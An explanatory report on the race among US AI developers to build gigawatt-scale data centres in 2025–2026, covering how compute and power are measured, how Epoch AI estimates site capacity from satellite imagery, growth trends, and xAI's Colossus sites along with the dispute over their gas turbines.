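# The 2025 race among US AI developers to build computing capacity

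## What was being built in 2025, by whom and why?

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. In 2025, US technology companies began building these centres on a new scale, with single sites designed to draw about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the average consumption of the city of Seattle. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Elon Musk's much younger firm xAI owned most of the computers inside. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, were two of the heaviest users, but they rented nearly all the computers they used.

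Epoch AI, a research group, tracks AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts several buildings as one AI data centre if they are within about 10 km of each other, share a hardware owner or an operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. Such a site does a different job from an ordinary cloud data centre, which runs many small, unrelated tasks, such as websites and email. In *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, Microsoft described Fairwater, its new site in Wisconsin, as a single supercomputer in which hundreds of thousands of chips can work on one model.

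### Chips, networks and training

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the main seller. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium respectively. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Developers measure a model's training compute, the total work of training it, in FLOP, and they rate chips by FLOP per second.

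Training a leading model takes far more computation than one chip can do in a reasonable time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ a second, so one H100 would need some 8,000 years. At full speed, 100,000 H100s, about the capacity xAI used, would need a month, but no real training run sustains full speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35% of full speed for the main phase of training when they estimated costs at two Chinese developers. At 35%, the Grok 4 run would take about twelve weeks.

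Training a model means repeating one loop trillions of times. The model takes in text cut into small units called tokens, predicts the next one, compares its prediction with the real text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to do slightly better next time. To spread the work, engineers give each chip a slice of the data. Each chip does its calculations and sends the results to all the others, and then all the chips update the model at the same time. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, points out in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow step therefore delays the whole job and leaves the other chips idle.

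That is why chips have to be close together as well as numerous. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the network where Meta trains its models, the delay between GPUs in different racks (cabinets of servers) in the same zone of a building is 7 times as long as within one rack. It is 15 times as long across zones and 30 times across buildings. The delay grows because the signal passes through more switches and longer cables. Builders therefore pack the chips tightly, with 72 GPUs in one standard Nvidia rack. The rack draws over 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes and about ten times as much as a rack in a data centre without AI. Air can't carry that much heat away, so the racks need liquid cooling.

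A training cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to train one model together. A data centre may hold one cluster or several, and a cluster may cover several buildings, as Meta's does. Microsoft has gone further by linking its Wisconsin site to one in Atlanta with dedicated fibre-optic cable, arguing that no single place offers enough land and power. Developers probably did not need to link distant sites yet. Epoch AI judged in late 2025 that planned single sites were growing fast enough to hold the largest training runs for another two years, though it acknowledged that spreading the work makes spare power easier to use.

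### Units for capacity, power and money

Since chips differ, a plain count of them says little. Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the sum:

H100e = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The operations are on 8-bit numbers, the format that most frontier training runs use, as far as Epoch AI knows. Epoch AI gives the example of Google's seventh-generation TPU, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100e. The unit is convenient but crude, because it leaves out memory and network quality. Two sites with the same H100e can do different amounts of useful work.

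The other common measure is electrical power, which is reported in two easily confused ways. IT power is the electrical capacity that serves the computers. Facility power adds cooling and other overhead, typically 20 to 50% more. By default, Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest operators and by 1.4 for everyone else. By that estimate, a site with one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of facility power has about 710 to 830 megawatts for its computers. Both figures are the most that can be drawn, and actual use averages 60 to 80% of that.

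Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) equates a gigawatt with the power used by around a million US homes. That estimate is a little high, because the average American household uses 29 kilowatt-hours a day according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), which puts the figure at about 830,000 homes.

Companies pay for computing capacity through capital expenditure or rent. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Rent is a running cost, such as what OpenAI pays a cloud company for computing time. The cloud company's purchase of the chips is capex, so adding it to OpenAI's rent counts the same machines twice.

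Lead time, the time from planning a project to using what it produces, also matters for judging the promises of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is very fast for construction but very slow by the standards of AI. A company that wanted capacity in 2027 had to commit to it in 2025, before it knew what its models would be able to do or how many people would pay for them.

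### Three uses for the same chips

Developers use chips for experiments, final training runs and inference. Experiments include trial runs at various sizes, testing new ideas, producing artificial training data and training models that are never released. Final training runs produce the models that developers release. Inference means running a finished model to answer users or do work for them. Experiments and final training runs together make up research and development (R&D) compute.

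All three can run on the same hardware, so a chip that is answering users isn't available to researchers. OpenAI's first racks at its site in Abilene, Texas, were used for both kinds of work from the start, according to OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025). The technical demands differ somewhat, because training moves large volumes of data among all the chips, whereas inference sends small messages that have to arrive quickly. But inference doesn't need to happen near the user, since a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and a model takes about ten seconds to write a long answer. Developers can therefore put a site wherever there is power and use it for either purpose.

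Final training runs take a small share of developers' spending on R&D computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on rented computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it for R&D and about $2 billion for inference. About $500 million, a tenth of the R&D spending, went to the final runs for released models. The estimate is rough because the totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter's figures were still projections. Denain and Wu later found that final runs took about 23% of R&D computing costs at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose those costs when they went public. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

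OpenAI's computing was split about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, while a higher share had gone to R&D in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). R&D hadn't shrunk, but inference had grown faster. Epoch AI cites projected R&D compute spending of about $9 billion for 2025. Inference grew partly because there were more users and partly because of "reasoning" models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes these models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they respond. Each step uses computing power.

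### Owners, renters and suppliers

The largest data-centre operators, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google (owned by Alphabet), Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. Microsoft alone had over 400 data centres in 2025. The hyperscalers own most of the world's AI chips, which they rent to customers, supply to their own AI laboratories, and use to run products such as search and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Even Epoch AI is unsure what share goes to each use. The split also varies by company, since Meta has no cloud business and Oracle uses its AI chips mainly for cloud customers.

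The developers of the most advanced models stood in quite different positions:

| Developer | Position in 2025 | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Independent; rented nearly everything | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Independent; rented nearly everything | Amazon, Google |
| Google DeepMind | Division of Google | Google's own stock |
| Meta's AI division | Division of Meta | Meta's own stock, plus rented capacity from late 2025 |
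| xAI | Independent; owned most of what it used | Its Colossus sites in Memphis, Tennessee |

A company's total stock of AI chips is a poor guide to how much computing capacity its AI laboratory can use. Google owned more AI chips than anyone else, but according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about half of its capacity went to its cloud business, and DeepMind shared the rest with other internal users.

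CoreWeave, in the first row of the table, is a specialist AI cloud, a smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips. Larger companies use such firms too. Meta has signed a deal with CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents some capacity from specialist clouds and then rents it to its own clients. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone, including Google and Amazon, which also make competing chips. Anthropic deliberately runs its models on chips from all three to avoid depending on a single supplier.

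A single site can involve several companies. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the campus, and Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Amazon's Project Rainier is simpler. It is a cluster of Amazon's own chips, spread over several US data centres, that mainly serves Anthropic, as Reuters reported in *Amazon launches AI infrastructure project, to power Anthropic's Claude model* (2025). Elsewhere the arrangement is often secret, and outsiders can measure a building without knowing who uses its computers.

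The distinction between companies that owned computing capacity and those that rented it was also becoming less clear. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to investing $50 billion in American computing infrastructure.

### Why developers wanted more

The main technical reason was a finding from 2020, when a team at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction errors shrink along a smooth curve as its training compute grows. A developer could therefore estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying to train it. Developers acted on this, and the training compute of leading models came to grow about fivefold a year. If a run in 2025 used the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, growth at that rate would bring the figure to 100,000 × 5 × 5, or 2.5 million, by 2027. Epoch AI made this calculation but noted that longer runs would need fewer chips. No data centre operating in 2025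 came close to that size.

The 2020 finding concerned errors in predicting text, and lower error doesn't translate neatly into usefulness. Companies that sell computing tend to make a stronger claim. Amazon told readers that the more computing Anthropic devotes to training Claude, the smarter and more accurate it will become. By 2025, developers wanted chips for more than ever larger final training runs. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that year, used less computing in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks its development as a whole probably used more once experiments are included.

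Demand from paying customers was the more immediate pressure. When Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would rent many more of Google's chips, it had over 300,000 business customers, and the number of accounts worth more than $100,000 a year had grown almost sevenfold in twelve months. It gave customer demand, research and safety testing as reasons for the deal. Serving growing demand takes more chips even if a developer trains no new models.

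Rivalry was another motive. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, invested heavily in data centres and staff because he was frustrated with the quality of the company's earlier AI work, according to Bloomberg News' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta will build gigawatt-size data centers* (2025). OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank appealed to national rivalry, promising in OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) that their joint venture would "secure American leadership in AI". That promise was partly political, and it is hard to say how much it influenced any investment decision.

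### 2025 in dates

- **21 January:** OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX launched Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI.
- **July:** xAI released Grok 4, which it had trained at its Colossus 1 data centre, as Ostrovsky notes.
- **14 July:** Zuckerberg announced two giant Meta sites, Prometheus and Hyperion, as New India Abroad reported.
- **18 September:** Microsoft presented its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin.
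- **23 September:** OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more Stargate sites in a statement by OpenAI (2025).
- **23 October:** Anthropic announced a large expansion of its use of Google's chips.
- **29 October:** Amazon announced that Project Rainier was in use, as Reuters reported.
- **12 November:** Microsoft announced its second Fairwater site, in Atlanta, in *Infinite scale* (2025).

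## How large did the biggest sites become, and how is that known?

In late November 2026, the largest AI data centre in the world was Colossus 2 in Memphis. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the name xAI took after SpaceX absorbed it that year. Epoch AI estimated that the site had 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 MW of IT power. That was roughly 18 times the computing capacity of the largest site in August 2024, which had about 80,000 H100e.

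Companies rarely publish figures for the size of individual sites, and those they do publish may describe capacity they hope to have. Most public figures are therefore outsiders' estimates. The most detailed free source is Epoch AI's database, which covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power in November 2026. Its reliability depends on how its researchers estimate the number of chips in a building from photographs of the roof.

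### Finding a site

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media. These sources sometimes give only a rough location. After learning that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because they looked like an Amazon data centre in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they also found new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

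A modern AI data centre looks like a huge flat-roofed warehouse except for the equipment around it, which includes cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when builders cleared the land and put on the roof. Counting the fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less. These cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

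Air-quality permits fill some of the gaps. A data centre normally needs one for its diesel backup generators, and the application lists how many there are and how large. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site, in which case the generators' combined capacity is a good guide to the site's peak power. But the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that, and the plans in a permit may change.

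This search method mostly errs by missing sites. Those under 100 MW are hard to spot, and the database's coverage is best in the United States. At its launch in November 2025, the database held 13 sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated the share at 46% in December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. World capacity is itself an estimate, based on financial reports and analysts' guesses at chip sales, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Low coverage matters less for the biggest sites, because the researchers look for those first, but they think they have probably missed at least one.

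### From fans to megawatts

Computers turn practically all the electricity they use into heat, so a site can't run more of them than it can cool. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from visible features, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

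The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their capacity is 210.5 MW according to the model. The building's permit states how much water the towers can handle, which implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it, but this is a weak test because they had tuned the model partly on those same figures. They expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 500 MW is probably between 360 and 700 MW.

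Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause larger errors. When the researchers applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The researchers can't use the model on Amazon's standard buildings at all, because those have no obvious cooling fans outside.

The best protection against error is to use several sources. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six, including cooling equipment, chip numbers and direct reports of power capacity. Estimates of each building's facility power from these sources range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

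### From megawatts to chips and dollars

If a company has disclosed its chips, the researchers can estimate a site's IT power from them instead of from the fans. They multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to cover the other computing equipment. They trust this method more but can seldom use it. Usually they have to estimate the number of chips from the power instead. They assume that a site contains whatever chips its owner was buying about three months earlier, and divide the site's IT power by the power each chip needs. They then multiply the number of chips by the speed of each to get the site's computing capacity.

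That assumption can make a computing estimate wrong even when the power figure is right. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of revisions, records a change in late 2026 to the estimates for a site that uses Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch revised its view of which chips the site held and would hold, which cut the projected capacity from 222,000 to 151,000 H100e. The projected power barely changed, from 457 to 453 MW.

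Cost is the roughest estimate. Epoch AI multiplies a site's IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. It uses the same rate for every site, chip type and year because the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. Actual costs vary with discounts, local wages and tax breaks.

The table applies the conversion to Musk's two Memphis sites. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2* (2026), and the last three rows are calculated from them by division.

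| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 276,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| IT power | 340 MW | 946 MW |
| Estimated cost | $12.9 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100e per MW | 812 | 1,175 |
| Cost per MW | $37.9 million | $37.8 million |
| Cost per H100e | $46,700 | $32,200 |

Computing capacity per megawatt rose by about 45%, while cost per megawatt hardly changed. The flat cost follows from the $38 billion assumption and is not a finding, and the fall in cost per H100e also depends on that assumption.

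The gain in computing per megawatt is better supported, because chip counts are available for both sites. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* quotes a count of roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips plus about 30,000 of the newer GB200 for Colossus 1. An H200 counts as one H100e, and Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB200 counts as about 2.53. The total for Colossus 1 is therefore about 276,000 H100e (200,000 + 30,000 × 2.53).

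The chip counts for Colossus 2 come from the S-1, which SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public. It describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips drawing 210 MW, a second of 110,000 GB300s drawing 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s drawing over 400 MW. These add up to 440,000 chips, or 1,112,000 H100e at the same 2.53 each. Their power adds up to 830 MW, and multiplying by 1.14 gives the 946 MW in the table.

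But the filing described the expansion as the next phase. Epoch AI concluded that it was in place by June 2026 because images showed enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. Both are a little below the company's figure of 946 MW, but the gap is well within the method's error, so the images support that figure without confirming it exactly.

### What satellites miss

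Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing capacity, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a building, their type or the power they use. A Federation of American Scientists report accepts that ordinary satellite cameras can't see chips or racks. The cameras also can't show how fast a fan is turning, so the images indicate how much power a site could draw rather than its current use. The report, whose author helped with Epoch AI's image analysis, makes a narrower case for using satellites to check on construction.

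Her main example is a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images made it possible to check the claim.

In January 2026, Musk made a much bigger claim, calling Colossus 2 the "first Gigawatt training cluster in the world". The same kind of check contradicted it. According to *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, satellite images showed about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI estimated the IT power then in use at 239 MW.

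Land area is easy to measure from above but is a poor guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI traced the outlines of three campuses and measured 0.39 square kilometres for Colossus 1, 3.5 for Abilene and 11 for Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana. By late 2026 Abilene had nine times the land of Colossus 1 but less than four times its computing capacity. Hyperion was still under construction.

Images also can't show whether a site holds one training cluster or several, and the largest data centre need not have the largest cluster.

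### The record since 2024

The table lists each site that took or extended the record for computing capacity. The entries up to May 2026 come from an analysis Epoch AI published in June 2026, and the last two come from its later estimates. The right-hand column shows the trend line Epoch AI fitted to the earlier entries, 3.3-fold growth a year, and continues it through the last two.

| Date | Largest site | Owner | H100e | Trend line |
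|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 | 93,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 | 170,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 | 260,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 | 380,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 | 480,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 | 590,000 |
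| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 | 640,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | 790,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | 840,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,430,000 |

Growth of 3.3-fold a year means doubling every seven months, which is close to the rate in the table. The increase from 80,000 to 1,475,000 is 4.2 doublings in about 27 months, or roughly six and a half months per doubling. Starting from Colossus 1's 100,000 gives just under seven months. The last two rows are the better test, because the researchers didn't use them to draw the trend line. Colossus 2 was about a third above the line in June and almost exactly on it in November.

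The seven-month doubling time is a rough estimate. When Epoch AI reran the analysis 1,000 times with random errors added to the dates and capacities, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year, equivalent to doubling every five to ten months. The capacity of the largest site also rises in jumps because it depends on a handful of construction projects. In June 2026, the researchers expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

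Ranking sites by power can give a different order from ranking them by computing capacity. In early November 2026, just before Colossus 2's latest expansion, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with 1,037 MW to Colossus 2's 946 MW. But Colossus 2 had about a third more computing capacity, because its Nvidia chips do more calculations per watt than the chips at New Carlisle.

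### A forecast from April 2025

Researchers counted individual supercomputers before there was a database of the buildings that house them. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. They ran automated searches, used a language model to extract system names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, and checked the candidates by hand. They included a system if it was on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of existing capacity, and coverage is very uneven, with almost half of Meta's chips included and none of Apple's.

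The trends are based on the 57 systems that ranked among the world's top ten when they began operating. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. About half of that growth came from using more chips and half from faster ones. Hardware cost and power each roughly doubled every year. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, a US government supercomputer that drew 13 MW and cost about $200 million. In March 2025 it was Colossus 1, which drew about 300 MW and cost about $7 billion.

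The paper then extends these trends to June 2030, when the leading system would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware alone and need 9 GW. It also gives values for the years between, which can now be compared with what SpaceXAI built:

| | Forecast for June 2026 | Colossus 2 in June 2026 | Forecast for June 2027 | Forecast for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 300,000 | 440,000 | 500,000 | 2 million |
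| H100e | 500,000 | 1.1 million | 1 million | 20 million |
| Facility power | 600 MW | about 1.3 GW | 1 GW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | about $25 billion | $25 billion | $200 billion |

The power and cost figures for Colossus 2 come from applying Epoch AI's standard rates to its 946 MW of IT power. On nearly every row, the site was about a year ahead of the forecast. It wasn't the only outlier, since Meta's Prometheus had already passed 500,000 H100e by the end of May. The forecast was low partly because it included government machines, which have grown more slowly. Pilz and colleagues noted that using only companies' growth rates would have given higher numbers.

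They thought the chips and the money for 2030 were attainable. They were much less sure about the power, because 9 GW is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no industrial site uses nearly that much. They expected developers to spread training over several sites instead. The largest site in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking of current and planned data centres is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. That would be slightly more than the paper's 2 GW for that year and about a quarter of the 9 GW for 2030.

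### Why the doubling times differ

People quote several doubling times for AI computing, and they are easy to mix up.

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the largest site | since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| IT power of the largest site | since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| World stock of AI computing capacity | since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
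| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to March 2025 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Power of leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to March 2025 | 2.0-fold | about a year |

Most of the apparent drop in doubling time from nine months to seven probably comes from counting different things. The nine-month figure includes both government and company machines and is based on 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's record series covers only company sites and uses 8-bit arithmetic, which newer chips do much faster. When Pilz and colleagues looked only at company machines and 8-bit performance, they found growth of about 3.2-fold a year, which also means doubling roughly every seven months.

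Power grows more slowly than computing capacity because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Epoch AI found that the single-site power record rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to about 950 MW in 2026, doubling every ten months, or growing about 2.3-fold a year. Computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, so computing per megawatt improved about 1.4-fold a year, close to the 45% difference between the two Colossus sites.

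The world stock, by contrast, is the total capacity of all the AI chips sold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that this stock was doubling every seven months, and *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of six to eight months. The largest site has grown at about the same rate, although companies could have expanded the stock just as fast by building more sites of the same size. The largest site's share of the total has therefore stayed roughly constant, and was about 3% at the end of 2025.

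New capacity, the amount added each year, doubles at the same rate as the total stock only while growth is steady. At 3.3-fold annual growth, about 70% of the stock is less than a year old. If the stock is 15 million H100e, companies added 10.5 million of that in the past year. If they added another 10.5 million the following year, the stock would still grow by 70%, even though new capacity had not grown at all. A slowdown in building would therefore be visible in new capacity well before it was clear in the total.

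## How did xAI build Colossus so fast, and what became of it?

xAI put its first data centre, Colossus 1, in an empty factory and ran it partly on gas turbines while the local utilities were still building its grid connection. In the first confidential draft of its S-1, SpaceX wrote that the first cluster came online in 122 days. The draft gives about two years as the industry benchmark for a new 100 MW data centre. That benchmark includes putting up a building, which xAI didn't have to do, but the pace was still remarkable. Epoch AI puts the site at 25,000 H100e on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September.

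### An empty factory and temporary power

xAI built Colossus in a vacant Electrolux plant in south-west Memphis. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes how the company filled the plant with copies of one standard unit, a rack of servers with its own liquid cooling. Because the liquid removes the heat at the rack, xAI didn't have to redesign the hall around the computers, and its crews could repeat the same installation.

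Getting electricity was the slow part. The city utility and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, approved 150 MW at first and planned another 150 MW later. Some of the early supply came through an existing substation, but the rest depended on new ones. xAI also had to agree that the utility could cut its supply when the grid was under strain. To avoid waiting for the substations, xAI brought in generators driven by natural gas turbines and ran chips on them until the grid could supply enough power.

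xAI also uses large batteries to absorb swings in power demand. The chips in a training run work in step, so their demand can change sharply within seconds, faster than a turbine can easily follow. At its second site, xAI installed Tesla's Megapacks, which are lithium-ion batteries in containers.

xAI says that doubling Colossus 1 to 200,000 chips took another 92 days. Epoch AI dates the second 100,000 to February 2025, five and a half months after the first. Both can be right if xAI's count leaves out some of the preparation, or if Epoch AI's evidence lagged behind the work. The site reached its present size of about 276,000 H100e later in 2025.

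### Colossus 2 and the power plant across the state line

xAI then repeated the method on a larger scale. On 7 March 2025 it bought a warehouse of a million square feet in Memphis and 100 acres beside it, according to SemiAnalysis, the research firm that OODA Loop quoted. By 22 August the site had 119 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. SemiAnalysis notes that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to get as far.

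SpaceX's draft gives an even shorter time, 91 days, for bringing the first Colossus 2 cluster online. That can't be the time from the purchase of the warehouse. Epoch AI thinks the cluster was running by 19 October, 226 days after the purchase, when a satellite image showed the turbines connected and the batteries apparently complete. The company may have started its count in July, since 91 days before the image was 20 July and a post by Musk showed that xAI was installing racks that month. Seven and a half months from purchase to operation is still quick for a site of this size, but the lead over the two-year benchmark is much smaller than the eightfold one in the draft.

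The speed of construction again depended on power, and by then turbines were unpopular in Memphis. The city's chamber of commerce had said in May that xAI would not install any there for the new project. In mid-2025 xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, installed turbines there, and built power lines to Colossus 2. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval.

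xAI rented many of the turbines, which spared it from having to order and wait for its own. Its main supplier was Solaris Energy Infrastructure. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that about 400 MW of Solaris's 600 MW fleet was serving xAI, and that xAI accounted for 1,140 MW, or two thirds, of the company's order book. About 240 MW of that was at Colossus 1. The other 900 MW was to belong to a joint venture in which Solaris held 50.1% and xAI 49.9%.

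### The third building

In January 2026 Mississippi officials announced that xAI would invest more than $20 billion in another data centre, in Southaven. xAI called it MACROHARDRR and planned to start operating it in an existing building in February. The state's incentives included exemptions from sales tax on computing hardware and software, waivers of corporate income tax and much lower property taxes. xAI's finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, said that the Memphis and Southaven sites would eventually have about 2 GW between them.

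Overlapping names make this building hard to track. SpaceX's first draft uses "MACROHARD" for Colossus 2, but Macrohard is also a software project with Tesla. In an April 2026 legal complaint, the civil-rights organisation NAACP refers to a planned "Colossus 3" near the Southaven power plant. This is probably MACROHARDRR. Epoch AI lists a "Building 3" as part of Colossus 2, but its roof was half finished in June 2026. That doesn't fit the description of MACROHARDRR as an existing building, so Building 3 may be a different project.

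No Colossus 2 estimate from the first half of 2026 includes computing capacity from a third building. Epoch AI expected Building 3 to be complete in February 2027 and to bring the site to 1,824,000 H100e and 1,531 MW of IT power. About half of that increase was in place by late November 2026.

### The dispute over the turbines

The US Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds or operates a major source of air pollution. A permit can oblige the operator to install pollution controls. xAI ran turbines at both of its power sites before it had permits for them.

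The dispute began in Memphis. In May 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit legal group, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines operating at Colossus 1. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that xAI had permission for only 15. Even that permission seems to have come after the photographs were published. According to *Primary documents*, an unsigned chronology of the dispute, the local health department issued the permit for 15 turbines and published a "Nonroad Engine Decision" on 2 July. Nonroad engines are portable machines that federal law regulates separately from fixed plants. The NAACP and another group appealed on 16 July.

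Nine days later, an xAI executive wrote to Mississippi's environmental regulator about plans for power supplies in the county that includes Southaven. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the regulator told xAI that month that its turbines there would be exempt. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI installed the first three on 1 August.

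The NAACP's lawyers think it is absurd to call these machines mobile. They say in a court filing that each weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also took a stricter view than Mississippi. In January 2026 it confirmed that large gas turbines like xAI's need permits, according to *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* by Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP.

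Mississippi gave xAI a permit for 41 turbines in March. NAACP (2026) objected that the regulator had held the hearing on an election day, almost three hours away from the people affected. xAI was also running turbines without a permit, and in April the NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech over at least 27 of them. Together, these could generate at least 495 MW, about equal to Epoch AI's estimate of Colossus 2's IT power at the time, so the suit concerned most of the site's electricity. By June, Southaven had 57 turbines, up from 18 the previous summer, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

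#### How much pollution?

Most of the pollution figures in the case are calculations. Earthjustice, which represents the plaintiffs, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the plant has the potential to emit more than 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, as well as up to 180 tons of fine particles, 500 tons of carbon monoxide and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. "Potential" emissions normally means what a plant could release if it ran at full capacity all year, so actual emissions are probably lower. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports much higher allegations from later in 2026, with over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde. The increase in the number of turbines may explain part of the difference.

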